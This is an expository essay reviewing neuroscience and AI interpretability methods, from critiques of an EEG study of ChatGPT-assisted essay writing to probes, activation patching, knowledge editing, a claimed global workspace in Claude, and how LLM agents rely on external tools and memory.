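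The researchers estimated connectivity between electrodes, roughly how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another a moment later. Connectivity was strongest in the people without tools, weaker in those with a search engine and weakest in those with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays. After the first session, 15 of the 18 could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users who now wrote without tools had reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta rhythms, two frequency ranges in the EEG. Kosmyna and her colleagues called the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

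Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praise the study for starting important research but raise several problems with it. They calculate that a design of this kind needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With the more usual target of 80%, the same calculation gives about 100 people, still nearly twice the number in the study.

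The statistics are also hard to check. The researchers ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes, enough for about 50 false positives at the usual 5% threshold. They say they corrected for this where they made multiple comparisons, but not how strictly. A "significant connection" was one that was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of them does not show how strong the connections were in either group. The order of the groups was also less consistent than the summary suggests. Stanković and colleagues read the results as showing that the ChatGPT users had more significant connections in the beta range than the unaided writers.

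The fourth session is the weakest part of the study. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the people they resembled least had already done so three times. The former ChatGPT users were also returning to familiar topics. To separate lasting harm from lack of practice, the researchers would have needed another group that kept the same tool for a familiar topic.

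Suppose the difference in the first three sessions is real. It could have at least three explanations, and they may all be partly true.

Connectivity may fall because people think less, but also because they change their strategy, shift their attention or lose interest. Most people took the result to mean that the ChatGPT users thought less, which is a reverse inference.

ChatGPT users may also have divided their time differently from unaided writers. Suppose connectivity is 10 while people compose sentences and 6 while they read and judge someone else's. In a 20-minute session, an unaided writer composes for 18 minutes and reads for 2, which gives an average of 9.6. A ChatGPT user composes for 8 minutes and reads for 12, which gives 7.6. The ChatGPT user's average is about a fifth lower, even though connectivity during each activity is the same for both people.

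Or they may have typed less. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) explains that alpha and beta rhythms normally weaken when the brain controls movement, as it does during typing. A weaker rhythm doesn't necessarily mean weaker connectivity, so we can't predict from this alone which way typing would shift the result. But the study reports some of its main effects in these rhythms, so we should check how much each group typed before attributing a difference there to thinking.

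To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to measure other things along with the EEG:

| Explanation | What to measure | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Less thinking | Pupil size, reported effort, and how well people can explain and defend the essay's argument afterwards | Less effort at every stage, and a poorer grasp of the argument |
| Thinking divided differently | A recording of the screen and of where people look, with the EEG split into planning, prompting, reading and editing | Similar EEG in both groups within each stage, but different amounts of time spent on each |
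| Less typing | Every keystroke, plus a control task in which people copy out a text | A difference that shrinks when researchers compare stretches with equal typing |

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* has little of this information. The researchers did not divide writing into stages or examine the strength of the brain rhythms, and they list both omissions among the study's limits on its website.

The difficulty people had quoting their essays is the most striking behavioural result, but it fits the first two explanations about equally well. Someone who did not compose a sentence will find it harder to repeat, even if they thought hard about whether to keep it. A person can also understand an essay without being able to recite any of it. Asking people about their arguments would have been a better test. The researchers did this but, as Stanković and colleagues point out, did not report the answers.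 People who used a search engine quoted about as well as those with no tools, so relying on a tool does not always make quoting harder.

Comparing separate groups is also difficult, because people's brain activity differs a lot during writing. *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* (2026) describes an attempt to predict people's brain activity from what they typed, using numbers that a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) computed from the text. For prose, the regions that different layers of the model predicted best were 62% the same within one person, but only 41% between two people. With 18 people in a group, a few unusual writers could noticeably shift the average. It would be better to record the same people with and without the tool, in a random order.

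Nobody seems to have published a direct replication yet. In *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a larger trial planned at Heidelberg University. They will measure pupil size and use fNIRS on the cortex while 160 students write an essay with either ChatGPT or a plain text editor. The students will have no time limit. Some people in the earlier study said they had felt rushed, which may have made them rely on ChatGPT more than usual.

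A trial with dental students suggests that AI tools do not always lower brain activity. In *Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training on Learning Performance*, students who trained in virtual reality with AI support had higher activity than a control group in all four brain areas that the researchers compared using fNIRS. The trial differed from the essay study in task, tool and measure, so it does not contradict that study, but it makes it unlikely that using AI has a single effect on the brain.

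### Does behaviour have to come first?

Commenting on the EEG study in The Tulane Hullabaloo's *AI reliance may have detrimental cognitive effects new study finds*, the psychologist Benjamin Deen says that students who have a chatbot write an essay should expect to learn less from the assignment, and adds, "We don't need a neuroimaging study to tell us that."

Tests of learning seem more informative so far. Chen and colleagues cite randomised trials in which students did better with a chatbot and then worse when they lost access to it. In a later study, students who asked the chatbot for explanations learned more, while those who asked for answers learned less. Averaging EEG recordings across both kinds of student would have hidden this difference.

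John Krakauer and colleagues made a general argument of this kind in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017). It goes roughly like this:

1. The same behaviour can come from different neural circuits. Barn owls and mammals both locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, but their circuits do this in different ways.
2. So a description of a circuit does not, by itself, reveal what problem the animal is solving.
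3. Interfering with a circuit can show that a behaviour depends on it, but not what it contributes.
4. Researchers therefore need a careful analysis of the behaviour, including what it achieves and what its components are, before neural data can explain it.

One example is Parkinson's disease, which makes people move slowly. When researchers asked patients to reach for a target at set speeds, the patients' fast movements were as accurate as healthy people's, but they needed more attempts to produce enough of them. Patients seemed still able to move fast, but doing so had apparently become less worth the effort. This result gives researchers a reason to look for circuits that weigh effort against reward, which a scan of slow movements would not have suggested. Without it, they might naturally assume that the damaged brain can no longer make fast, accurate movements, and look for the circuit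 responsible.

The argument is convincing as a warning about explanation, but researchers don't always have to finish studying behaviour before they study the brain. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported neurons in the rat's hippocampus that fired when the rat was in a particular place. The recordings led to much new research on how animals find their way. But the discovery depended on the rats being free to move around, because the firing would have meant very little in a rat that never left one spot.

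Step 4 matters most for the essay study, because "writing an essay with ChatGPT" can mean anything from pasting in the question to arguing with the chatbot for an hour. Until researchers know which of these the participants did, they don't know what behaviour the EEG is supposed to explain.

### Two proposals for a more situated neuroscience

Marshall argues in *Relating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2009) that it is too simple to treat the brain as the hardware on which thinking runs, as many psychologists do and Marr's levels encourage. Which procedure suits a task depends on the body that has to carry it out. A creature that can move its eyes and head does not need to store a detailed picture of a room, because it can look again. So researchers can't choose the procedure first and consider the body and brain later.

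He wants neuroscientists to treat brain, body and surroundings as one coupled system, in which each continually changes the others. They could analyse the whole system or just its neurons, depending on the question. He uses Hutchins's cockpit to argue that some representations are partly outside the head, and sees neuroscience as a way to find out how the inner and outer parts connect.

Marshall admits that critics say this approach lacks a specific framework and clearly testable predictions. His example of a research programme is Lawrence Barsalou's theory that concepts rely on the same processes as perception, so that thinking about a hammer partly re-creates seeing or holding one. Imaging shows that areas involved in perception are active when people think about meanings, but people on both sides of the debate have said that the data are not yet enough to choose between this theory and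 its rivals. The example also concerns what happens inside one person's head, so it does little to show how neuroscientists would study a cockpit.

Michael Anderson's proposal is easier to put into practice. In *After Phrenology* (2014), he suggests describing a brain region by its activity across many kinds of task, which he calls its functional fingerprint, instead of giving it one label. For example, a region's fingerprint might be 0.4 for tasks involving action, 0.3 for language, 0.2 for vision and 0.1 for emotion. Researchers can then compare regions, or compare the same region in two groups of people, without first deciding what each region is for. Anderson expects the most useful descriptions to be about controlling action, because he thinks brains evolved to do that. In an earlier article that Marshall quotes, Anderson argued that cognitive science should keep the idea of representation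 but tie it to moving and acting in a changing environment.

A region's fingerprint depends on which tasks researchers have studied. Most of the data come from people lying still in scanners, so a region that matters mainly when someone walks, talks or handles a tool will have a misleading fingerprint. Anderson's method needs data from portable recordings, which are only now becoming good enough to use for this purpose.

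### When it is reasonable to keep the surroundings fixed

A defender of ordinary brain imaging can reply that every experiment holds something fixed. A physiologist who measures how the heart responds to exercise keeps the laboratory at one temperature, without claiming that temperature has no effect on the heart. Similarly, researchers scan people in identical scanner surroundings so that they can attribute differences in brain activity to the task.

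This is a good reply when the setting makes little difference to the comparison. Researchers have found that the language network responds to speech much as it does to print, so experimenters lose little by only showing sentences on a screen. The reply is also sound if the conclusion is as narrow as the experiment, for instance that two tasks differ when people do them lying down without tools.

A controlled comparison misleads when a different setting would change its result. In Delhi, the schoolchildren were much better than the working children at written division but far worse at selling. A researcher who tested children only at desks would get the wrong idea of who was better at arithmetic, even if the experiment was perfectly controlled, and scanning their brains during the test would not correct the mistake.

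It also fails when changing the surroundings is one of the ways people do the task. Many Tetris players turn a piece on the screen to see where it fits. If an experimenter lets volunteers press the button only after they have chosen a place, they must turn the piece in their heads, and a scan will show the brain areas they use for that. Those areas may have a much smaller role when the same people play at home. The experimenter can find out by scanning them with and without this restriction, since a Tetris button is one of the few tools that work in a scanner.

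## What do the internal states of a neural network show about how it works?

Researchers who could record every neuron in a person's brain, whatever tools the person was using, might still not understand how that person thinks. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the usual methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor, for which they had all the data they needed and already knew how it worked.

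### A chip as a laboratory animal

The system was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one number each). A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the adding circuit. That circuit is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

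An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

They also removed each transistor in turn. In 1,565 cases this made no difference, in 1,560 none of the games would start, and in the remaining few hundred some games started and others did not. Each transistor in this last group does a small job, such as part of an addition, that some games need and others do not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has transistors specifically for Donkey Kong.

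The other methods gave equally tidy results. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, although Jonas and Kording knew these transistors had no direct connection with brightness. Average activity in each region of the chip, which is roughly what fMRI measures in a brain, showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for estimating how regions influence one another got some connections right, but in Pitfall it failed to detect that the accumulator, which holds the chip's running results, influences the registers.

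Finally, they reduced the recordings from all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The chip needs both signals, but someone who found them would still not know how it adds two numbers.

The test was a little unfair to neuroscience. A chip has much less redundancy than a brain, which can lose a neuron without noticeable effect. The games were also poor experiments, because starting any of them involves many different operations at once. Jonas and Kording say that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single sum. This supports Krakauer's view that researchers need a careful analysis of behaviour before neural data can explain it. The study shows that complete data and standard analyses are not enough to explain how something works, although it doesn't show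 that these methods fail on brains.

### Four ways to look inside a network

A language model is nearly as accessible as the simulated chip. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "bat" in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Its numbers may at first reflect both the sporting and the animal meaning, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier.

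Researchers can change any of these numbers and run the same text through again to see what difference the change made, whereas no neuroscientist can put a brain back into exactly the state it was in before. They also know the program, the hardware and what the training rewarded. But as Keller and Eisenmann point out, researchers still can't predict everything a large model will be able to do, or say how it does it. They know each multiplication, as Jonas and Kording knew each transistor, but they lack a description that connects the multiplications to the model's behaviour.

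Researchers use four main methods to find that description. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations, such as whether a film review is favourable.

Single units in a neural network often respond to several unrelated things, so the meaningful pieces may be patterns across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into such patterns, called features. It learns a long list of possible features and is trained to rebuild each activation from as few of them as possible. Suppose two units both have an activation of 3. This could be three times a single feature that activates both units equally, or two separate features, one for each unit. The autoencoder would use the single feature. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature and name it.

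In ablation, researchers switch off a unit or remove a feature and see what the network can no longer do. In patching, they copy an activation from one run of the network into another. For example, a model may give "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Scrambling the numbers for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Researchers then run the scrambled version again but put back the original activations in one part of one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.47, this part has restored

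(0.47 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.51,

or about half of what the scrambling destroyed.

| Method | Closest counterpart in brain research | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Decoding | A classifier can read the information. The network may not use it. |
| Sparse autoencoder | Reducing recordings from many neurons to a few patterns | These features are one way to describe the activations. Other lists may do as well. |
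| Ablation | Lesions | The behaviour depends on this part, though not necessarily on this part alone. |
| Patching | Stimulation, as when Romo's team replaced a vibration with electrical pulses | Changing this activation is enough to change the output. |

A negative result from ablation is hard to interpret. When researchers remove an attention head, later heads sometimes compensate, so a head can matter in normal use even if removing it changes nothing.

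### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from the 2009 scan of a dead fish. The equivalent in AI is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any method that finds a learned mechanism in it has made a mistake. Using sparse autoencoders, researchers have found apparently meaningful features in random networks. Some causal methods have also produced apparently successful explanations of random networks.

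The researchers show how easily this happens with BERT, an early language model. They randomised its weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was favourable. Many correlations passed the usual significance threshold, as expected from so many tests, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them. But a probe also classified the reviews better than chance, which the correction doesn't address.

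The probe can succeed because even a random network assigns different numbers to "dreadful" and "delightful", and the probe can learn which numbers go with bad reviews. The probe has then learned something about film reviews, while the network has only turned different words into different numbers.

The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with many randomised copies of it instead of with guessing. Researchers run the same method on every copy and calculate

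p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (number of copies + 1).

If 3 of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold if none does as well.

The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised copies each time:

| What the probe reads | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised copies |
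|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable (BERT) | Every layer does much better. | No layer is significantly better, though later layers come closer. |
| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb (BERT) | Scores peak in the middle layers. | Only the middle layers are significantly better, and by much less. |
| Latitude and longitude of places from their names (Pythia-160m, a small language model) | The probe does far better, even before the first layer. | The final layers are clearly better. |

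In the third test, the researchers kept the numbers that the trained model first assigns to each token and randomised only the layers after that. A probe on those first numbers explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. A probe on the output of the random layers explained about 38%, while one on the output of the trained layers did slightly better than the probe on the first numbers. The trained layers therefore seem to add something to the model's representation of geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

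These results show that this probe, on these reviews, gives no good evidence that BERT's layers compute whether a review is favourable. BERT may still contain information about this. The test takes little work, and a probing result is hard to interpret without a similar check.

### When several explanations fit

An explanation needs to do more than pass the test, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny system whose input, X, is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals the input.

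A researcher looks for the circuit responsible by testing each candidate with everything else switched off. When only unit A is left on, the output still equals the input, so A seems to be the whole explanation. The same is true of B. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't settle which is responsible, because A and B are equally simple. If the researcher instead removes one unit at a time, neither removal changes the output, so they might conclude that neither unit matters.

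Researchers can test an explanation by changing a unit's value and checking the network's output. Suppose the input is 0 and a researcher forces A to be 1. The output becomes 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to be 1 similarly rules out an explanation that includes only A. The explanation that includes both units is consistent with both results.

This was easy because we already knew about both units. In a large network, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which changes would reveal them. The paper says that until researchers have found such changes, they should report all the explanations that fit. Someone who thinks a network implements one true algorithm can accept this advice, since they also need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

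### Does finding a fact help to change it?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact helps researchers change it. They used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. For each fact, they used patching to estimate how much information about it each layer carried. They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one layer at a time so that the model would give a false answer, such as that Paris is in Italy.

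Editing generally worked no better where patching had a stronger effect. We would expect it to work better there if facts were easiest to change where the model stores them. At layer 6, the recommended layer for editing GPT-J with ROME, the correlation between patching effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%.

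ROME worked at almost every layer that Hase and colleagues tried, with an average score above 96% at all but the last, so there was little variation within a layer for patching to predict. But they found similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also tried four variants of the task. In the variant most like patching, the patching results did predict success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using those results to choose the layer.

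This may mean that patching doesn't find where a model stores a fact, or that it is possible to override a fact without editing the place where the model stores it. The second case would be like an office putting a wrong address on its letters by reprogramming the printer instead of changing the customer's file.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) supports the second explanation. The researchers fitted a single mask, which blocks selected parts of an edited model, to a set of edits. It reversed more than 70% of edits outside that set. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that such edits mostly stop the model from retrieving the old fact but leave it in place.

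Since 2023, researchers have had mixed results using localisation to choose where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in blanks in text instead of writing it from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers where patching had the strongest effect were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98, but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33. *Behemoth* (2026), which used models trained on invented facts, found patching of limited use for choosing layers. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), however, reports that locating facts in individual neurons gave better edits than earlier methods that relied on patching, so a finer search may help.

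Researchers often also treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a behavior is located in a model. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that this inference can go badly wrong. They repeated a well-known experiment in which probes pick out the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a suitable pattern to those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads usually had little effect. This looks like excellent evidence that truthfulness is located in a specific part of the model.

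Then they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. The best edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as retraining the model to be truthful, but so did the best edit at the random heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone worked as well as retraining. None of the five had scored well on the probe.

A head can therefore be a good place to steer a model even if the model stores nothing there. The chosen heads did have a small advantage when Wang and Veitch measured how the model rated fixed answers instead of what it wrote, so they may be special in some weaker sense. The result also makes brain stimulation harder to interpret. A surgeon who stimulates a site and distorts a patient's view of a face has learned that the site can affect face perception. But nobody can search for the best pattern of current at a hundred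 other sites, so we don't know how many of them could do the same.

### A language network in language models

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used Fedorenko's comparison between sentences and made-up words to find specialised units in 18 language models. Switching off those units made the models much worse at language tests, but switching off random units did not. Activity in the selected units also matched recordings from the human language network better than activity in random units did.

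This goes further than a probe because it shows that the models depend on these units. It is weaker evidence that the units are only for language. Units chosen for responding strongly to ordinary sentences may be important for almost anything a model does, and random units are a weak control. The human evidence is stronger because people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic. An equivalent result would be hard to get for a model, which normally reads the sum and answers in text.

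AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same approach to look for units specialised for reasoning and for thinking about other people, and found them in some models but not in others. If one model has such a specialisation and another can do similar tasks without it, the specialisation is probably not necessary for those tasks.

### A shared workspace in Claude

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes working separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where many of them can use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, argues that the company's language model, Claude, has something that works like this workspace. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

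They began by looking for information that the model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's later output, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the result gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W × J × h.

Here h is the activation, J is the average effect of this layer on the last one, and W converts the last layer's activations into scores for tokens. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. An activation's J-space component is the part that a few such tokens can describe, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

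Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. In one, the model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations, and its answer changed from 8 to 6. If an activation measures 5 in the spider direction and 1 in the ant direction, for example, the swap makes these values 1 and 5 and changes nothing else.

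In 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word 70% of the time. This could be because the direction for "ant" already contains a bit of "6". To check, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the answer.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space component matters more than the rest of the activation. They averaged activations over many prompts that implied the same unspoken word, then split this average into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. When they stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6%.

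The most interesting experiment separates information that the model contains from information that it uses. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question that followed:

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
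| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four tasks, so a researcher who read only the activations would have thought that the model used the name in all of them. The swaps suggest that the model uses the name to answer questions about the language, but keeps to Spanish some other way when it writes.

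Some of the other results are weaker. If the workspace makes information available to many processes, swapping "France" for "China" should change the answer to any question about the country. Swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 trials at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The lens can also find only concepts that a single token expresses, so it may miss much of what the model works with.

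The researchers defined the J-space by its effect on what the model says, so that effect is unsurprising. Its role in unspoken reasoning is better evidence. Random weights are also an unlikely explanation for the spider result, since a random network would not have answered 8. Wang and Veitch's results give more reason for doubt. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with one particular edit to the remainder, not with the best possible edit. At Wang and Veitch's random heads, that kind of edit usually failed, while the best possible edit succeeded.

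Even if the J-space does everything Gurnee and colleagues claim, it differs from the workspace in the theory. They say that Claude has no clearly separate specialised processes competing to enter it. In the brain, the workspace also sends signals back to the processes that supply it, whereas information in Claude passes through the layers only once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, comment on the claim in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They discussed the work with one of the researchers for several weeks before it appeared, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. Outside Anthropic, *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example with a model that anyone can download. It concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has experiences.

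### From a readable signal to an explanation

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare how researchers have studied brains and artificial networks, and set out five principles for getting from a signal to a mechanism. They add that every result depends on how researchers measured it. Patching, for instance, can give different answers depending on how they scramble the text. The principles are roughly these:

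1. Treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. The explanation may lie in single neurons, in features, in circuits or in patterns across a whole population. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode information about a task after leaving out every neuron that responds selectively to it.
2. Find out whether the system uses the information, usually by changing or removing it.
3. Find out what a part does, as well as whether it matters. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops it singing properly at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions, so its effect says little about the region's own job.
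4. Work out how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse waits to move, activity in both halves of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, the activity there soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait was over. So each half can keep the plan and restore it in the other.
5. Check what stays the same in other conditions and other networks, and then reconsider the first choice. Some circuits in language models keep the same algorithm as training continues while the particular heads that carry it out change.

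Researchers don't have to follow these steps in order, and few studies could cover all of them. A probe alone doesn't reach the second step. The spider experiment gets further. Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions across many units instead of single units, showed that changing one direction changes the answer, and predicted specifically that it passes on to later layers which animal the question is about. But the swap doesn't show which later parts of the model look up the number of legs, or how. Similar swaps worked in two other Claude models, though less often in one of them, and all three models come from the same company.

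Hu and colleagues also warn against treating a mechanism in a model as a discovery about whatever the model resembles. If Claude has a workspace, neuroscientists can use it to make more precise predictions about the brain, but they will have to test those predictions on brains.

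## What does the inside of a model leave out when it works with text, tools and other agents?

The experiments on Claude looked at one answer at a time. People increasingly give language models jobs that take many steps, and developers build AI agents to do them. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, stored memory and an environment it can act on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the ordinary program code that calls the model, runs its tools and selects the text the model receives next.

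### An agent at work

Suppose someone asks an agent what the train tickets for an office trip will cost.

1. The harness gives the model the request, a list of tools and the name of a notes file that the agent saved last week.
2. The model writes a command to open the file. It only produces text, so nothing has happened yet. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text: 14 people are going to Leeds, and the company gets 15% off.
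3. The model runs again on the longer text and writes a command to look up the fare. The harness fetches it from the railway's website and adds £38.50 to the text.
4. The model writes a command for a calculator, 14 × 38.50 × 0.85, and the harness adds the result, 458.15.
5. The model writes the answer, £458.15, and a command to save it in the notes file.

The weights stay the same throughout, and a program can always recompute the activations from the text. So later steps can use what the agent finds out about the trip only if it is in the text or in a file.

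| Where the information is | What is there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How to write a command, what a discount is, that Leeds is in England | Until somebody trains the model further |
| Activations | Whatever the model computes as it chooses the next word, perhaps including that the fare is still missing | While the model processes the text |
| Text so far | The request, the contents of the notes, the fare and the total | Until the task ends or the harness cuts the text |
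| Outside files and websites | The saved notes and the railway's current fares | Until somebody changes them |

If the railway raises the fare to £40, the agent will answer £476, although nobody has changed anything inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the text so far to working memory and the stored files to Otto's notebook. They add that the results of an agent's actions affect its weights only if developers later train it on records of those actions.

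### Moving work out of the model

Developers often improve an agent without changing the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how they do this. Memory files keep facts from one session to the next. Skill documents spell out procedures that the model would otherwise improvise each time, and protocols set the format in which it exchanges information with tools and other agents.

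Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to add a feature to a large program, run the tests and submit the result. With only a prompt, the model has to keep track of the program's structure, the project's conventions and its own progress all at once. With externalisation, it looks up the structure in a file, follows a written procedure for the conventions, and leaves the harness to order the steps and check the results. The model may be the same in both cases, but its task is easier in the second. They compare this to a shopping list, which lets people recognise the items instead of recalling them, without enlarging their memory. The speed markers in Hutchins's cockpit do the same for pilots.

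Zhou and colleagues conclude that intelligence is then "no longer localized in the model alone". They cite Clark and Chalmers for this but don't adopt their view of what minds are, and say that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance. Someone who thinks that all the real thinking happens in the model could accept all their engineering claims. Zhou and colleagues explain why externalisation should help, but we can't work out from their review how much of a particular agent's success is due to it.

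Van Duijn and colleagues ask what the unit of analysis should be. They describe research on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Language models coordinated badly at first, but played reasonably well once researchers added steps for reasoning explicitly and checking moves. So a researcher who tested only the model and one who tested the whole system, including these steps, would disagree about whether language models can coordinate.

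This doesn't prove that the ability belongs to the whole system. The model might already have been able to coordinate, and the extra steps might only have helped it show this. Van Duijn and colleagues make the same point about children, who may fail a test because they misunderstood the question. Researchers could choose between these explanations by looking inside the model with and without the extra steps, but they have hardly begun to study agents this way. The book reviews evidence on five topics, from understanding language to consciousness. For agents studied as they interact, it lists no evidence on any of them from changing a model's internal states, and almost none about what those states represent.

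### Explaining a model and explaining a system

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that explanations of a model have limited power to explain the system it belongs to. A model gives only a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding program chooses one. If a model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.6 and "York" 0.4, a program that always takes the most likely token will write "Leeds" every time, while one that draws at random according to these probabilities will write "York" about four times in ten. Even with a complete explanation of the two probabilities, we could not tell which program was running.

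This gap is small, since anyone can read the rule for choosing tokens, but it widens when the system includes tools, memory or several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that in such a system, a feature inside the model may be "simply a pointer to some cognitive process distributed elsewhere in the system".

The train tickets show how this could happen. As the model writes the command to open the notes, a researcher might find an active feature for company discounts and conclude that the model knows the discount. But at this point the 15% figure is only in the file. If somebody had changed it to 20%, the model's input up to then would be the same, and so would all its activations, but the agent would go on to answer £431.20. The feature leads the model to the figure but doesn't contain it. Otto's twin, who has 51st Street written in his notebook, is in the same position before he looks.

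Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for this limit but don't test it experimentally, so we don't know how often features are pointers of this kind. The limit also follows partly from their definition of mechanistic interpretability as the study of the model alone. They acknowledge that the field developed this way for historical reasons and that researchers could look for causal mechanisms in whole systems, in which case the notes file would be one part of the mechanism and the feature another.

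### A web agent that invents buttons

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried the usual interpretability methods on an agent that used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to work on live websites. At each step, the harness gave the model a list of the actions available on the page. Of the 2,071 actions the model chose in the study, 32.6% weren't available. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, although it could have clicked on "Shop".

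A probe could often predict these mistakes before the model had written a word. Given one invented action and one real one, it gave the invented one the higher score about 80% of the time. The researchers then changed the activations along the direction found by another probe, at the point where the model starts to name the page element. This removed up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If these rates held for all the actions in the study, the share of invented ones would fall from about a third to about a tenth. (An action that exists on the page may still be the wrong one for the task.)

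This result is impressive for anyone who wants to stop the mistakes, but it reveals little about how the model makes them. The researchers looked for the responsible parts by amplifying or disrupting individual attention heads and feed-forward layers. Some of these changes made the model invent actions, but the actions were gibberish, unlike the sensible-looking search boxes it invents by itself. Changing several parts together fixed at most 8.9% of the mistakes. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text, but found no features clearly connected to the problem.

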